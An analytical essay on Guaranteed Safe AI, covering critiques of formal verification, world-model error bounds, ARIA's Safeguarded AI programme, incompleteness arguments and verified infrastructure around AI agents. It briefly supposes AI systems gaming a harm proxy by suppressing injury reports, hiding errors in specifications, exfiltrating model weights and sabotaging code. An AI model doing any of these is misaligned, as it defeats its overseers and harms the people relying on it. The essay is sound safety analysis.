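The proof checker is the strongest part of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of only 300 lines and write that even the most powerful AI cannot prove a falsehood. That is true of a consistent logic but not of every program that implements one, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. Verified kernels reduce this risk, but they do not show that the world model or the specification is right.

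### Dickson's objections

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the plan, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The critiques Ammann considered most substantive were Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself or whether a transistor might break. Around half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so by that estimate perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

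Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence could never hurt anyone might require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a human body would also require accurate data about its starting state. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

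Finally, nobody has produced a comparable proof for any physical product. Manufacturers don't supply proofs that a drone cannot crash or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money even if AI posed no new dangers, so Dickson takes their absence as a sign that they are impractical. Even with a proof, the buyer would have to establish that the machine they received matches the one the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all.

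### Narrower properties

One reply is that many of the proposed guarantees are much narrower than "this DNA is harmless". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

Suppose a synthesizer must refuse every sequence on a list. The proof has to cover the program that compares sequences and the controls that stop the machine, but not what a virus would do to a human body. Dickson's point about cell simulations is therefore irrelevant to this property, although the objection about matching the machine to the proof still applies.

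The narrower property also gives less protection. The synthesizer could still make a dangerous sequence that was not on the list, and a proof about logins would not stop a thief with a stolen password. Tegmark and Omohundro make the broader claim too, since they want design software to produce only what is "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objection is convincing against that claim, but not against the proposals for access control.

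Dickson describes supporters of the plan as mostly wanting to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the plan does not depend on reaching zero, because the specification can allow for some probability of harm. This is a fair correction, and it makes the target easier to meet, but the doubts about modeling remain because calculating that probability still requires a world model.

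### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define. Whether a chatbot follows the rule "never give harmful advice" depends on facts about the person it advises. For example, a painkiller that is safe for most people may be dangerous for someone with a bleeding disorder. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but verifying compliance would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

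Developers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of reported injuries. This might work well until a capable system starts to optimize it, because the system could reduce reports by discouraging people from making them. A specification for a powerful planner therefore has to be much more accurate than one for a weak system.

Engineers can make the problem easier in several ways, each with a drawback. They can write rules for a whole vehicle instead of its pedestrian detector, but few AI systems have a safety rule as simple as keeping a minimum distance. They can impose very cautious rules, such as giving the AI no incentive to influence the outside world, but these may also prevent useful work. They can learn people's preferences from data, but even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit many different sets of preferences. Or they can write the specification in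 logic and use neural networks to define words like "injury", but the proof would then depend on those networks being right.

### How accurate must the world model be?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the plan has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters now have to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that they list the specific dangers and work out why each one would or wouldn't occur.

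Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because people can criticize or monitor an assumption only if they know about it, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

They also argue that the guarantee can take the model's errors into account. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever has happened before. If a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it stays safe in the real world is at least:

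(1 − ε)ⁿ

An error rate of one in 1,000 per step guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. Raising that guarantee to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

Finding a trustworthy value for ε is harder. Engineers might estimate ε from past data, but a capable system can choose actions that lead to situations unlike those in the data. If the system searches for plans that look safe in the model, it will tend to find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong, just as it would exploit a flawed measure of harm.

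A third response is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weak because such an AI needs only one plan that works, and it can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might adopt. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be in a form that no human could audit.

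People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to allow for a set of possible human behaviors and prove the system safe for all of them. This could work for a robot that must avoid pedestrians, since there is a limit to how fast people can run, but it is less promising for a chatbot. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. If the model allows for everything a person might do after reading a message, the verifier would reject almost every message because some possible reaction could lead to harm. Ruling out some of those reactions would require a reliable theory of persuasion.

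### Do cheap proofs change the picture?

AI could not yet verify large programs when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, but they hoped it soon would. Omohundro later wrote, in response to Ammann's post, that AI theorem proving and verified software would soon be widely available. The proofs about 123 open-source libraries show that this is already starting to happen for software.

This weakens Dickson's argument from the absence of earlier proofs, but only for software. Verified programs were rare largely because writing the proofs took so much expert labor. For drones and viruses, the main obstacle is the lack of an accurate model, and making proofs easier to write doesn't make the model more accurate.

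The history of the largest public project of this kind fits that distinction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The original aim was to have AI do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

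In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped plans to fund a team to build specialized AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director by May 2026, wrote in that month's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million went to tools for modeling and verification instead. Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

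ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active and completed theory projects and an open call for cybersecurity proposals.

ARIA said it made these changes because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It did not cite a failed attempt to model a power grid, so the changes do not show that Dickson was right. But the programme will now produce less evidence about whether the original plan works outside software.

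Cybersecurity does have a good precedent. In HACMS, a US defense research program, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a similar demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one skeptic largely agreed with another that the hope of verifying non-trivial safety properties was "risible", but thought the proposals for software security were worth saving.

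As proofs become easier to produce, trust in a verified system depends more on its specifications and assumptions. Ammann's plan therefore includes tools to help people find hidden assumptions and odd cases in them. Ammann leaves open how much the programme can rely on AI that may not be aligned with its developers' aims. If such an AI writes the world model or the specification as well as the proof, it can introduce an error that no proof checker would detect.

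### Does incompleteness make verification impossible?

Some researchers argue that the plan is impossible in principle. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behavior above a certain complexity. The work was inspired by Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI.

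The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it.

Let x be a record of one input to an AI system, its output and the policy it must follow. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of the record. Hasan proves that for any sound formal system T, once n is large enough, T cannot prove any statement of the form:

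P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. A program could then search through all of T's proofs until it found one, and print the x that the proof mentions.
3. This program needs to contain only a description of T, the search procedure and the number n. Writing down n takes about log n bits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
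4. The complexity of x is therefore less than n. But T proved that it is more than n, and T is sound, so this is impossible.

The theorem is correct, but Hasan's conclusion about safety does not follow from it. The theorem is about proving that a behavior is both compliant and complex, whereas a safety verifier only has to prove that it is compliant. The obstacle is proving complexity, since Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove high complexity even when no policy is involved.

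Suppose a policy limits a car to 30 miles per hour. The input is a camera image with a complexity of a million bits, and the output is a speed of 25. Proving compliance means proving that 25 is no more than 30, which is equally easy for every image. T may be unable to prove that the image is complex, but the compliance proof doesn't depend on that.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on one verifier to recognize every safe behavior. This is sensible, but it would not avoid the supposed limit. If T could not prove that a behavior complies, there would be no proof in T to attach.

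Some policies cannot be checked in every case. If a policy requires that a program never delete a file, no procedure can correctly decide whether every possible program complies, and every sound formal system will fail to prove compliance for infinitely many programs that do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results of this kind. One is that verifying even simple properties of a certain idealized type of transformer can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper concludes that no general guarantee of alignment is possible, though narrow problems may be solvable.

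These results concern procedures that must work for every program or network of a given kind. An engineer needs only one working system and can design it so that a proof is possible. The developers of seL4 did this, although no procedure can verify every operating system. A gatekeeper can reject any action that comes without a proof that it is safe. It will block some safe actions, so it is incomplete, but it is still sound.

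Similar confusion arose over an earlier paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containing a superintelligent AI is mathematically impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research center at the University of Cambridge, objected to popular summaries that presented the paper as showing that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences.

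Tegmark and Omohundro make the opposite mistake when they use another of Gödel's theorems, on completeness, to argue that provable safety is the only safe path. They are right that in a formal model of a computer, which has a finite number of states, either some sequence of steps breaks a given safety rule or there is a proof that none does. But the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find or check, and an attacker may use a physical effect that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

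The theorems therefore don't establish how many of an AI system's useful actions a gatekeeper could approve. People would have good reason to keep a gatekeeper that approved most of them, but they would be tempted to switch off one that blocked nearly everything.

### Verifying the infrastructure around a model

A more modest approach is to verify the computers and networks around an AI model instead of the model's behavior. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents and, as the paper discloses, could benefit from this recommendation.

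Their reason for verifying the surroundings is that companies will soon run too many fast AI agents for people to watch. Some of those agents may have harmful aims, or outsiders may have tampered with their training data. The paper suggests building:

- networks that provably limit how much data an agent can send out
- boundaries that stop one agent from interfering with another's work
- rules such as "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C", with a proof that the network enforces them
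- logs that provably record every event and that nobody can alter

None of these requires a definition of harm or a model of human psychology. Suppose a company's AI model takes up a terabyte, and a verified network lets agents send out at most a gigabyte a day in total. Stealing the whole model over that network would take at least 1,000 days, however clever the agents are and whatever they want. Such a proof rules out a whole class of attacks, whereas ordinary security work fixes one weakness at a time.

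The limit applies only to the routes that the formal model includes, so it would not stop an employee from carrying the AI model out on a disk. A gigabyte a day is also more than enough to leak passwords or the key ideas behind a training method, so the company would have to consider those smaller secrets when choosing the limit.

Gekker and colleagues accept that formal verification can't remove every risk, so they combine it with permissions, risk management and studies of how AI agents might attack. An agent with permission to edit a bank's software could insert a subtle flaw without crossing any verified boundary. The verified log would record the edit accurately, but someone would still have to notice that the change was harmful.
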